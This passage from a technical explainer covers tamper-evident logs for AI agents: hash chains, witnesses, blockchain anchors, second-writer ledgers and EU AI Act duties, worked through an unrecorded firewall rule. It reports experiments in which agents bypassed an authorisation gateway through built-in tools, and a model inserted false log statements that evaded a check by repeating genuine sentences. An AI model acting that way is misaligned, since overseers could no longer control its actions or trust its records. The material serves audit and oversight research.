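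Tampering is detected only if someone asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the company knows nobody will ever check a particular signed root, it can tamper with the records under that root without risk. In their design, whoever receives a signed root must pass it on to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible.

### Placing checkpoints with outsiders

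A checkpoint contains what an outsider needs for these comparisons:

$$C_n = (n,\ \text{root}_n,\ t), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{log}}, C_n)$$

It is about a hundred bytes long, including its signature, and contains nothing about Dana or the firewall, so the company can give it to almost anyone.

The most direct arrangement uses witnesses. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) propose one in *Think Global, Act Local*, partly because earlier schemes in which users exchange checkpoints among themselves had hardly ever been deployed in practice. The company sends each witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof. The witness checks that the new log extends the one it last signed, then adds its own signature. The witnesses don't need to communicate. The auditor collects their signatures and decides how many she requires.

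That number matters a great deal. With $w$ witnesses and $s$ required signatures, a company can get both branches of a fork accepted only if at least

$$f = 2s - w$$

witnesses sign both. If the auditor requires three signatures out of five, one dishonest witness is enough, because it can sign each branch along with two honest witnesses that have seen only that branch. If she requires four, the company needs three dishonest witnesses. But then the log can't get an acceptable checkpoint when two witnesses are offline.

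A timestamp authority's signature shows that a checkpoint existed by a certain time, which exposes anything the company rewrites afterwards. But the authority signs whatever digest it receives without comparing it with earlier ones. The company could therefore have both branches timestamped at 15:00 and show each reader a different branch with a valid timestamp.

A transparency log is a public history tree, run by another organisation, in which the company can enter its checkpoints. If the company forked its history and entered checkpoints from both branches, anyone who read the log could see them. Someone would have to read the whole log, because trees ordered by time of arrival have no efficient proof that a given company made only one entry. The log's operator could also fork the log, so good transparency logs have witnesses too.

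A blockchain replaces the single operator with many computers that agree on one sequence of entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a smart contract, a small program on the chain, to store a root for each numbered batch of events. If the same sender submits two roots for one batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. They consider both Ethereum and "layer-2" chains, which process transactions cheaply and settle them on a main chain such as Ethereum. Many layer-2 chains rely on a single computer to order transactions. If that computer leaves out the company's entry, the company can usually submit it through the main chain, but the delay leaves recent records unprotected for longer.

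| Anchor | What the auditor has to trust | What happens if the company submits both branches |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | That enough of them are honest | An honest witness signs only one |
| Timestamp authority | Its clock and its signing key | It signs both |
| Transparency log | Its operator or the log's witnesses | Anyone who reads the whole log can see both |
| Blockchain | That the chain keeps running and never reverses old entries | The earlier one counts |

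Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets two parties settle a dispute without having agreed beforehand on whom to trust. This is mostly right, but their design still requires the auditor to know which contract and which sender identity belong to the company. A company with two contracts could record a different version of its log in each, unless it has already published a signed statement naming the right contract. The parties also need to arrange how to keep the records themselves, because 32 bytes on a blockchain can't restore a lost log.

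In *Aquareum* (Homoliak and Szalachowski, 2020), a protected area of the processor checks every update to the log, and a smart contract records each step from one version to the next, so two competing versions of the log cannot exist side by side. A customer can also use the contract to publicly demand an answer to a request that the operator has ignored. The auditor has to trust the processor's maker as well as the blockchain.

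None of that seems necessary for the firewall dispute, because the auditor and the insurer already exist, have different interests and could each act as a witness for almost nothing. A public blockchain makes more sense when the opponents are strangers, for example when one company's agent has instructed another's and the companies had no contract.

### How long the log stays open to rewriting

If the company places a checkpoint every hour on the hour, someone who takes over the log at 14:50 can rewrite everything since 14:00, including Dana's approval. Someone who arrives at 15:10 can't touch it unnoticed. For an interval $\Delta$ between checkpoints and a delay $\delta$ until the outside party has firmly recorded one, the longest period open to rewriting is

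$$W = \Delta + \delta$$

This limit applies to the company as well as to intruders, but only if the company keeps to its schedule. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an operator may deliberately delay an anchor and that detecting this requires an outside observer. A contract should therefore state how often checkpoints are due, and a witness should report a late one the same day, while people still remember what happened.

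Shorter intervals cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 100 anchoring transactions on a test network and measured an average of 91,800 units of "gas", in which Ethereum-type chains charge for computation. They then projected the cost of anchoring 100,000 events, assuming one event per second, an Ethereum price of $2,500 and typical fees:

| Events per anchor | Period open to rewriting | Cost on Ethereum itself | Cost on a layer-2 chain |
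|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar figures depend on the assumed prices. They equal gas multiplied by its price and exclude the separate fee that many layer-2 chains charge for publishing data on the main chain.

The assumption of one event per second matters even more for a firewall. An agent that makes 200 changes a day, with one event each, would fill a batch of 100 only every 12 hours, so the company could rewrite up to half a day of history before it was anchored. Such a company should anchor at fixed intervals instead. Hourly anchors on a layer-2 chain would cost about 20 dollars a year at the same assumed fees.

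Brömme suggests anchoring routine messages in batches but anchoring approvals, privilege changes and calls to outside systems immediately. For Dana's rule, the gateway could wait for a witness to sign a checkpoint that includes the decision record before sending the command. This adds a fraction of a second, and nobody can rewrite the decision unnoticed once the port is open. Waiting for a blockchain could take from seconds to many minutes, depending on how certain the company wants to be that the chain won't reverse the entry.

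When several agents anchor their own records, the records may not reach the blockchain in the order the events happened. Brömme explains that fees, batching and network delays can put a later record on the chain first. To show that Dana approved the change before the gateway acted, the auditor should use the sequence numbers and digests inside the log, because the anchor proves only that a record existed by a certain time.

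### Tests of the Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built their recorder in layers and tested five configurations, each of which adds something to the one before:

| Configuration | What it adds | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected | Median time per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain JSON log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs |
| Schema | Structured fields in CBOR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs |
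| Chain | Hash chain | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs |
| Merkle | A tree for every 100 events | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs |
| Full | Anchoring on a blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs |

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end. The chain exposed nine of the ten changes (90 per cent), with no false alarms. It missed the change to the very last event because each event in this design contains its predecessor's digest but not its own, and no later event held the last one's digest.

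The trees closed this gap because each root covers all 100 events in its batch, including the last. But 10,000 is an exact multiple of 100, so every event in the test belonged to a finished batch. In a log of 10,050 events, no root would yet cover the last 50, and the final event would be as exposed as it would be with the chain alone. The test also compared altered events with unaltered roots. An administrator who could rebuild the trees too would escape detection unless someone outside had the old roots.

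The fork test anchored the original log, used a separate recorder to produce a second version, and compared that version's roots with the anchored ones. This detected all ten forks. Any reliable outside copy of the roots, whether on a blockchain or held by a witness, would have given the same result.

Nearly all the extra time comes from the chain. Computing a digest of 500 bytes takes a modern processor about a microsecond, so most of the 42 microseconds that the chain added are probably overhead in the prototype, which is about 1,500 lines of Python. The slowest one per cent of events took at least about 4 milliseconds with trees and 30 with anchoring, because the recorder builds a tree and signs a transaction after every hundredth event. These times exclude sending the transaction. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. In a small check on 38 events from five recorded runs of a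 real coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4.

The researchers also searched for particular events in simulated incidents. Searching the plain log for policy checks returned 79 lines, of which one was relevant (a precision of 0.013). Searching it for delegated actions returned 13 lines, of which one was relevant (0.077). Queries on the structured fields returned only relevant events (1.0). This advantage comes from the fields rather than the cryptography, since the Schema configuration has it without a hash chain.

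All but those 38 events were synthetic, and the detection and search results come from single runs with attacks and questions that the researchers chose. They compared their system only with plain JSON and partial versions of itself, and left comparison with signed digests, timestamps and other alternatives without a blockchain to future work. They call anchoring on a blockchain the only tested configuration that allows neutral verification by a third party, but none of the other configurations they tested involved an outside party.

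The recorder's trees have a small flaw as well. When the number of events in a batch isn't a power of two, the software duplicates the last leaf to fill the tree. A batch with events $a, b, c$ then has the same root as one with $a, b, c, c$:

$$M(a,b,c) = H\big(H(\ell_a \,\|\, \ell_b) \,\|\, H(\ell_c \,\|\, \ell_c)\big) = M(a,b,c,c)$$

The recorder anchors $R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$, which doesn't contain the number of events either, so an auditor can't tell from the anchored value alone whether $c$ happened once or twice. Since 100 is not a power of two, every full batch in the test involved such duplicates. If $c$ were a payment, an auditor who looked only at the tree could accept a false claim that the agent had paid twice.

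An auditor who also checks the event numbers and the chain would notice, because the second $c$ would repeat a number and contain the wrong predecessor digest. Still, it is safer to remove the ambiguity by including the count:

$$R_t = H(n_t \,\|\, M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

Crosby and Wallach avoid the problem by marking empty places in the tree as empty, and the checkpoints of Meiklejohn and colleagues always include the log's size.

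### Stolen keys, new keys and old signatures

If a thief copies the company's signing key on 1 October, the thief can sign a complete false history of September, and every signature will verify. But the false history will not match the checkpoints that witnesses stored in September. Anchors therefore protect old records even after the key that signed them has been stolen. They also make it harder for the company to disown a genuine record by claiming that a thief signed it, unless the key could have been stolen before the record was anchored.

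Revoking a signing key is less effective without a timestamp from an outside party. In Fernandez's system, decisions signed before the revocation stay valid and later ones fail. But the verifier takes the time of signing from the signed record itself, so someone who stole the key could enter a time before the revocation. While the system is running, the verifier also rejects any record more than five minutes old, which stops most backdating. An auditor who examines the record years later can't apply that rule and needs the outside timestamp.

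Where the key is kept affects how easily someone can steal it. The released version of BioFirewall creates a development key and holds it in the same program that does the screening. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues warn that a real deployment needs a key in dedicated hardware or a managed store, a separate signing service and a verifier that can't sign. Dedicated hardware prevents an intruder from copying the key but not from sending it false records to sign. The company can reduce that risk by requiring several keys on different machines. Fernandez tested this for human decisions that needed two signatures. The system rejected all 1,000 attempts with one genuine and one forged signature, and all 1,000 attempts with the same signer counted twice.

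Companies should also replace keys on a regular schedule. The old key signs the new public key together with the current length of the log, and the gateway writes this statement into the log:

$$\rho = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{old}},\ pk_{\text{new}} \,\|\, n)$$

A thief with the old key could use the same step to introduce their own key, so a second key, stored offline, should also sign the statement. After the change, the company can destroy the old private key, because only the public key is needed to check old signatures. With keyed codes, the company must keep the old keys, and keep them secret, for as long as anyone may want to check the records.

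Some records must still serve as proof decades later, when today's algorithms may be weak. A large quantum computer could be used to forge the signatures in common use today, but it would threaten hash functions less. Brömme uses SHA-512 for long-lived records as a precaution, while noting that the US standards institute NIST still approves SHA-256.

A signature can outlast its algorithm if there is proof that it existed while forging it was still infeasible. Before the old algorithms fail, the company therefore computes a new digest of the record $R$ and its old timestamp $T_1$ with a stronger hash function, and has a timestamp authority sign the result with a newer signature scheme:

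$$T_2 = \mathrm{Sign}\big(sk_{\text{new}},\ H_{\text{new}}(R \,\|\, T_1) \,\|\, t_2\big)$$

If the company renews the timestamps in 2040 and someone learns to forge Dana's type of signature in 2045, $T_2$ still shows that her signature is older than the attack. The company can put many records into one tree and renew them with a single timestamp. The tree must include the original rule, policy and approval. The decision record contains only their old digests, so renewing it alone would leave the originals dependent on the old hash function. The archive also needs Dana's public key and the evidence that it was hers, so that the auditor of 2046 can tell who made the signature.

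## Actions that were never recorded and records that were false from the start

Three weeks after the change, the auditor exports the firewall's own history. It lists rule 218, added at 14:05:07, and rule 219, added at 14:06:31 by the same account, svc-netops. Rule 219 opens port 3306, the usual MySQL port, to the same 65,536 addresses, and brings the firewall from 42 rules to 43. The gateway's log has no decision record for rule 219, yet the log's hash chain is intact and its digests match the checkpoints that witnesses stored on the afternoon of the change.

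The cryptography has worked as designed, but a hash chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the gateway wrote them. The entries could have been false from the start, and the gateway could have failed to write one for some changes. *Auditable Agents* (2026) therefore has separate measures for the share of relevant actions that appear in a record and the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. The record of Dana's change has all its fields, but the log covers only one of the two rules added that afternoon, and the auditor learned of the other only from the firewall's history.

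Gaps like these also hamper real investigations. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face involved roughly 17,600 actions over five days, and investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs, according to Brian Kuan in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. Kuan has a commercial interest in the problem, since he develops an open-source recorder for agents and hopes to sell a witness service for it.

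### When only the harness writes the record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an auditor can learn from a record written only by the harness. They first searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that produced it. They found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log that the framework itself writes.

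A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16. Two people re-judged a sample of the audit's verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26 of 33, just under the researchers' 80 per cent threshold. The finding here therefore depends on the two models alone. Four of the sixteen projects had five or fewer code changes in the past year, and the audit excluded closed products such as Claude Code because their source isn't public.

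The researchers then added a hash chain to the record kept by one harness, the coding tool aider, and made the harness falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness computes it over whatever it writes. The runs demonstrate the weakness but don't measure how often it occurs.

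Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran the software exactly as released, and 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 left incomplete records for this or one other reason. Across all harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

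The refused calls never ran, so the record is missing only attempted actions, but an auditor may still need to know about them. In an example from *Auditable Agents*, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and a person approves a modified version. If the record starts with the second attempt, the auditor can't tell a clean execution from a retry meant to get around the policy.

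A careful reader might hope to notice that something is wrong. Dai and colleagues removed, changed or invented one item in each of 115 records and mixed the altered copies with the originals:

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

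Gemini detected the most alterations but also raised the most false alarms. Claude performed best on balance, detecting about half. The researchers had refined their method until a strong model, shown both copies, could no longer tell which was altered. Clumsier changes would probably be easier to detect.

The same models correctly named what had gone wrong in a run in 74 to 91 per cent of cases. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their quotations that had support beyond the agent's own words. Such a model could therefore write an audit report that identifies the right fault but greatly overstates the independent evidence for it.

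### Comparing two records in both directions

The approach that worked was to add a second writer, a party outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. Dai and colleagues placed it at the two points every harness has to pass through. One part logs each request to the model and each reply, and the other logs each program that starts and each file that changes. The harness can't write to this outside ledger, and a network restriction stops it from reaching the model except through the logged route.

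With $L$ for the items in the ledger and $R$ for the items in the harness's record, the comparison looks for both kinds of difference:

$$\text{left out} = L \setminus R, \qquad \text{invented or changed} = R \setminus L$$

The auditor must check in both directions. She finds the invented sentence only by looking up each recorded item in the ledger, and the missing reply only by looking up each ledger item in the record.

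| Test | Falsifications reported | Originals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which aider wrote falsely | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| New records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 1 in the second row makes the method look better than it is. A harness legitimately adds some text, so the comparison needs a list of exceptions, and the researchers extended this list after seeing the records. With only the exceptions they had named beforehand, the check flagged 37 of the 115 originals. The third row is the fairest test because the researchers had committed all the rules before the first run. Its zero covers only invented or changed items. When checking for missing items, the comparison correctly flagged 15 of the 84 records because SWE-agent had dropped calls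 from them.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false statements that would go unnoticed. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence occurred in the ledger. Counting each ledger item only once stopped these repeats from passing, but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. A company that compares firewall changes with decision records should also count each record only once, so that one decision cannot account for two identical rules.

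In another experiment, a program changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the record, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. The test program's exit code, logged separately, exposed the falsification in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. A second writer needs to observe events independently of the harness, because if it only copies what the harness passes on, it can record false results.

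The method cannot fully check the last tool output of a run. That output never goes back to the model, so the ledger holds only its exit code. The method also does not check the prompts that the harness writes. The experiments covered five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, all with the same operator. As stored in the tests, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it was used to check, though 1.08 times would have been enough.

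Dai and colleagues assume that the operator of the ledger is honest. They partly tested this by fetching the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. An operator who rewrites the log of model traffic risks exposure if the provider keeps such copies. But the provider has no copy of what happened on the operator's own machines, so it could not contradict a false exit code.

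### Why a company's own log can't prove full compliance

The missing record for rule 219 raises a broader question than whether Dana's change was permitted. Suppose the company tells its customers that a person approves every firewall change made by an agent. Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reads the evidence:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period covered
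- the records needed and who writes them
- the rule for deciding

The company might claim that every rule an agent added to fw-prod-01 in September met the policy version in force at the time. The company's own records can never prove this, however well it signs them.

The proof compares two possible histories. In $w_1$, the agent made only the change that Dana approved. In $w_2$, it also added rule 219 without approval, and the company left that change out of its log. The log is the same in both. If $R(w)$ stands for the records the auditor reads and $V$ for her decision rule, then

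$$R(w_1) = R(w_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad V(R(w_1)) = V(R(w_2))$$

She has to give the same answer in both cases. "The claim is true" would be wrong in $w_2$, and "the claim is false" would be wrong in $w_1$, so the only safe answer is "undecidable". The same is true of every log the company could hand over, because if a history without violations fits the log, so does another with one unrecorded violation. Checkpoints held by witnesses don't help, since they cover only the entries that the company submitted.

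Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. One unapproved change that the agent certainly made is enough, no matter how many other records are missing. But the auditor needs a complete record of approvals for the relevant period, because otherwise the change might have an approval that she hasn't seen.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented law-firm scenario. The policy requires a grant, approved by a signed-in person, for each email with an attachment that an agent sends outside the firm. The grant must name the recipient and the digest of the attachment. The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each keep a log for March 2026. The five evidence states lead to these results:

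| State | What the auditor has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Undecidable: a configuration doesn't show what the agent sent |
| B | Grant at 10:02:11, delivery at 10:02:15, same recipient and attachment in all three logs | This email complied, but the claim about March remains open |
| C | A confirmation in the agent's chat window, a delivery, and no grant in a complete server log | Violation, which refutes the claim about March |
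| D | An email without a grant reference, and a server log lost for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A valid, signed agent log with three emails, and four in the gateway's log | Undecidable for the fourth email |

State E resembles the firewall case most closely. No grant covers the fourth email, but other people could have used the same account, so nobody knows whether the agent sent it. If one of them sent it, a claim about the agent doesn't cover that email. The lost log in state D deserves a separate finding.

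### How far the second writer can be trusted

Zhao assumes that the second writer is accurate and outside the audited party's control, and that its record is complete where a conclusion requires it. The strength of any conclusion depends on how close these assumptions are to being true.

Whether a log counts as independent depends on whom the auditor is examining. In the email case, other teams at the same firm run the authorisation server and the mail gateway, so their logs are independent enough for checking the team behind the agent. If a customer doubts the whole firm, both logs are under the control of the party being examined, and the impossibility proof applies to them too. The customer would then need a log kept outside the firm, such as the one on the recipient's mail server. For the firewall, a hosting provider could supply this log if it manages the device and keeps the history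 itself.

The proof also assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and the falsified aider runs show that this assumption is not safe in general. Allowing invented actions doesn't make full compliance provable, since it only adds possible histories, but it does weaken some refutations. In state C, the agent's own log entry connects the email to the agent, so an insider who could forge that entry could make the agent look guilty of an email someone else sent. The gateway itself should therefore identify the sending program.

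Completeness is hardest to establish, because the second writer's log can have gaps too. The firewall never reuses a rule number, which helps a little. If the history shows rules 218, 219 and 220 in sequence, nobody added a rule in between and then removed both the rule and its history entry. But editing an existing rule uses no new number, so someone could widen rule 12 and delete the history entry without leaving a gap in the numbers.

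Accurate records can still mislead. *PCM* (2026), which proposes signed messages between agents, explains that a signed record shows that a call happened but not that its effect still holds, since a later event can undo it. It also doesn't claim to prove that something didn't happen, because the sender chooses which records to disclose. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) requires a statement of what each log is supposed to contain, because a missing entry is otherwise very weak evidence that something didn't happen.

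### Closing the other routes to the firewall

A gateway prevents most unrecorded changes to a firewall if it alone holds the firewall's password and no other route exists. *aiAuthZ* tested its gateway with two agent programs whose built-in shell, file and web tools were left on, and the model used those tools for the sensitive action without calling the gateway. The design therefore includes a check for overlapping tools, a network setting that limits outgoing connections, and a broker that supplies passwords only after the gateway has authorised a call.

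*ZeroGate* (2026) lists other routes that companies tend to overlook, including retries, direct library calls, background programs and second sets of credentials. It recommends testing the real installation. In the firewall case, someone would try to log in to the firewall from the agent's machine, using every credential the agent can find there. They would then switch off the gateway and confirm that no change gets through. The test takes little effort, but the company must repeat it whenever it installs a new tool or creates a new account.

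A map of all routes gives more assurance and takes more work. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) makes a no-bypass claim only if every reachable path to the same effect goes through the trusted components. Its audit found 11 bypasses, and the claim excludes the affected routes. The map covers only the routes the agent can reach. An administrator with a cable and the emergency password can still change the firewall, and so can the manufacturer's remote support if it has access. Most companies want to keep an emergency route, so they can't rely on the gateway's log alone.

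### Reconciling the gateway's log with the firewall

The firewall records changes whichever route they take, which makes its history a natural counterpart to the gateway's log. Let $F$ be the changes in the firewall's history and $G$ the outcome records in the gateway's log, matched by time, rule and request number. The company can then compare them every night:

$$F \setminus G = \text{changes without a record}, \qquad G \setminus F = \text{records without a change}$$

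Rule 219 belongs to the first group. A rule that the gateway reports as added but the firewall never received would belong to the second. The nightly run takes almost no computing time, but someone has to investigate each difference, and harmless ones will pile up if the two systems describe the same rule differently. Matching is much easier if the firewall can store a shared request number in a comment field.

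The gateway's log contains another clue. The outcome record for Dana's change holds the post-state digest 6ec5…08. If nobody touched the firewall afterwards, the next decision record for it should start from the same digest:

$$\text{post-state}_i = \text{pre-state}_{i+1}$$

At 14:20, the gateway refused a request to open port 22 on the same firewall. The decision record for that refusal contains a digest of 43 rules, so the digest doesn't match 6ec5…08. By comparing the two, the gateway could have raised an alarm within 14 minutes of the unrecorded change. Comparing digests detects changes made by any route but misses a rule that someone adds and removes between two readings. The firewall's history would normally show such a rule, unless the device keeps only its last hundred changes or an administrator clears the history.

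Ordinary crashes can also leave a log that differs from what happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted an agent's tool calls at chosen moments and compared the agent system's own log with a separate record kept at the target. The full system logged each action first as pending and then as complete. In one comparison, removing this step left all 170 actions that took effect without a final entry in the system's log, against none of 170 in the full system, though the design of the test nearly guaranteed this result. More usefully, the pending entries alone were not enough to establish whether an action had taken effect. When Xu prevented the system from querying the target, all 100 crashes that followed a completed action remained ambiguous.

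The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as a version without safeguards. When Xu made writes to the evidence log fail, 75 of 100 trials ended without a settled result, because the system does not mark an action as complete without evidence. The experiments used one machine at a time and a small database as the target. The slowdown might be quite different with a real firewall, which takes far longer to process a command.

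### Records that get lost or arrive late

A gateway that tries to write every record can still lose some under load. Jing found a complete log when actions ran one after another. When several programs wrote to the same log file simultaneously, records disappeared:

| Simultaneous writers | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Twelve lines were also torn, leaving only part of their text intact. The software that read the log skipped malformed lines without warning, so an auditor would have seen a shorter but orderly list. A file lock and a forced write to disk eliminated the losses in five repetitions at each level, but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

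These rates come from a stress test. Two gateways that together make 200 changes a day would rarely write at the same instant, but the company can't tell from the log whether they ever did. Having each gateway lock the file and read the latest chain digest before adding its record prevents the loss. If a separate program instead chains the lines after they reach the file, the lost records never enter the chain and every check passes.

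Jing also measured how searching slows down as a log grows. In a log of 50,000 lines, which a few hundred decisions a day produce within a month or two, finding the newest record took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Reading the file backwards cut these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. A gateway that searches the log before every change needs an index, or its operators will be tempted to delete old records for speed.

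Other records are merely late, so a comparison needs a cut-off time. If the reconciliation runs at 14:05:07, between the change and the outcome record, it will report a gap that closes half a second later. Wu and Zhang describe how to handle this. The company first lists which records each kind of action should produce and by when. With $d_q$ as the deadline for required record $q$, and $E(t)$ as the evidence the auditor has at time $t$, the account is complete at $t$ if

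$$\text{for every } q \text{ with } d_q \le t, \text{ there is a valid record } r \in E(t) \text{ that satisfies } q$$

The list of required records must be complete, and which records belong on it depends on what happened. For example, a refused request needs no outcome record from the firewall, so the lack of one isn't a gap. If the auditor can show that a required record is missing from everything available to her, the account is incomplete. If she can't show that the account is either complete or incomplete, the answer is "unknown".

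In one invented case, a final result is due at time 30 but arrives at time 40. The account is incomplete at time 31 and complete at time 41. The later assessment doesn't make the earlier one wrong, and the missed deadline remains on record. Similarly, if a company produces a missing approval only after the auditor asks for it, the auditor can accept the approval if it is genuine and still report when it arrived.

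Wu and Zhang also distinguish a complete account of one attempt from a complete account of all attempts. The records for rule 218 can be complete even though nobody has a full list of the changes made that day. Once the auditor establishes that rule 219 required its own decision record and that none exists, the account of all attempts counts as incomplete. The method cannot discover actions that are missing from every list, and Wu and Zhang have not tested it on a real system.

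### Attesting the machine that keeps the record

Someone could also have replaced the gateway's software with a version that records some changes and ignores others. Remote attestation addresses this possibility. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes to combine it with the signed record of an action. A security chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), measures each piece of software as the machine starts. It adds each measurement $m$ to a register $P$ that no program can simply overwrite, and later signs the register together with the outcome of the action and a fresh random number $n$ from the checker:

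$$P \leftarrow H(P \,\|\, m), \qquad Q = \mathrm{Sign}\big(sk_{\text{TPM}},\ P \,\|\, H(\text{outcome} \,\|\, n)\big)$$

The checker compares $P$ with the value for the approved software. In Sokolov's test, a correct report passed, and the checker detected a changed measurement, an old report sent again and a substituted outcome. The test ran each case once and used a software imitation of the chip, so it shows that the steps work together but provides little evidence about security on real hardware.

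For Dana's change, such a report would be evidence that the gateway's machine had started with the approved program, but not that the program recorded everything. An intruder who exploits a fault in the running gateway can leave the start-up measurements unchanged. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) notes that attestation has traditionally concerned the state of a machine. The paper's design also tries to attest whether an agent's actions fit its authorised task, but it covers only the actions it observes.

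Attestation also requires the company to update the approved values with every software release, and the auditor to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever checks the reports. Most importantly for rule 219, an attested gateway has no record of a change that never passed through it.

### What the auditor can conclude about the 43rd rule

The firewall's history and the digest from 14:20 agree that the firewall had a 43rd rule. The gateway computed that digest itself, so the company can't easily dismiss the history as a fault in the firewall. What follows depends on the exact claim:

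| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Version 12 permitted Dana's change | Confirmed, because the evidence for rule 218 doesn't depend on rule 219 |
| The gateway's log contains every change to this firewall | Contradicted |
| Someone approved every change to this firewall | Contradicted if the authorisation server's log is complete and has no grant for rule 219, otherwise undecidable |
| Someone approved every change that an agent made | Undecidable, because svc-netops doesn't identify who used it |
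| Rule 219 was the only unrecorded change | Undecidable without a complete history of the firewall |

The login that preceded rule 219 may show who was responsible. If it came from the agent's machine, the agent or an intruder there probably had a password that only the gateway should have had. The model provider's stored calls might then show whether the model requested the change. A login from the gateway's machine would suggest a lost record or tampered software, though somebody might also have deleted the record before the next checkpoint. If the login came from an administrator's laptop, a person most likely added the rule by hand, which would not contradict the claim about agents.

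Until the auditor has that information, her report should state that rule 219 has no decision record and that the person or program that added it is unknown. She has no basis for saying the agent opened the port without approval. The company also cannot keep telling its customers that its log accounts for every change.

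## What laws and standards ask of these records

Whether the missing record for rule 219 breaks a law depends on the agent's purpose and the company's industry. Many legal texts require a log, and some require protection against edits, but few require a record of why an action was allowed.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) imposes its logging duties only on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can qualify as high-risk through its use or through product-safety law. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. Under the Annex I route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

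Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider (the firm that supplies the system) to monitor it after sale
- helping the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to monitor its operation

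The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item comes from Article 14, on human oversight. It generally requires that people be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system, but not that they approve each action. Biometric identification is the exception. With some exemptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, much as version 13 of the firewall policy requires two approvers. This is the only case in which Article 12 expressly requires the names of the people who checked a decision.

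Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require a hash chain, signature or other protection against later edits. A regulator could argue that an editable log does not provide the "traceability" that the article requires, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by outsiders. But neither article requires a company to protect the log from changes made by the company itself.

The EU AI Act sets a short minimum retention period for logs. *Article 19* requires providers to keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control. If these duties applied to Dana's change of 8 September 2026, the company might be free to delete the record on 8 March 2027. A customer who discovered a data theft that summer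 could then find that the record was gone.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

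The Omnibus also strengthens the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can order such a provider to retain documents and fine it for supplying incorrect or misleading information. A provider that hands over an edited log therefore risks a fine if the edit is discovered.

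### When an agent that administers IT systems is high-risk

An agent that changes a firewall or an ordinary company's database usually falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. The closest entry in Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

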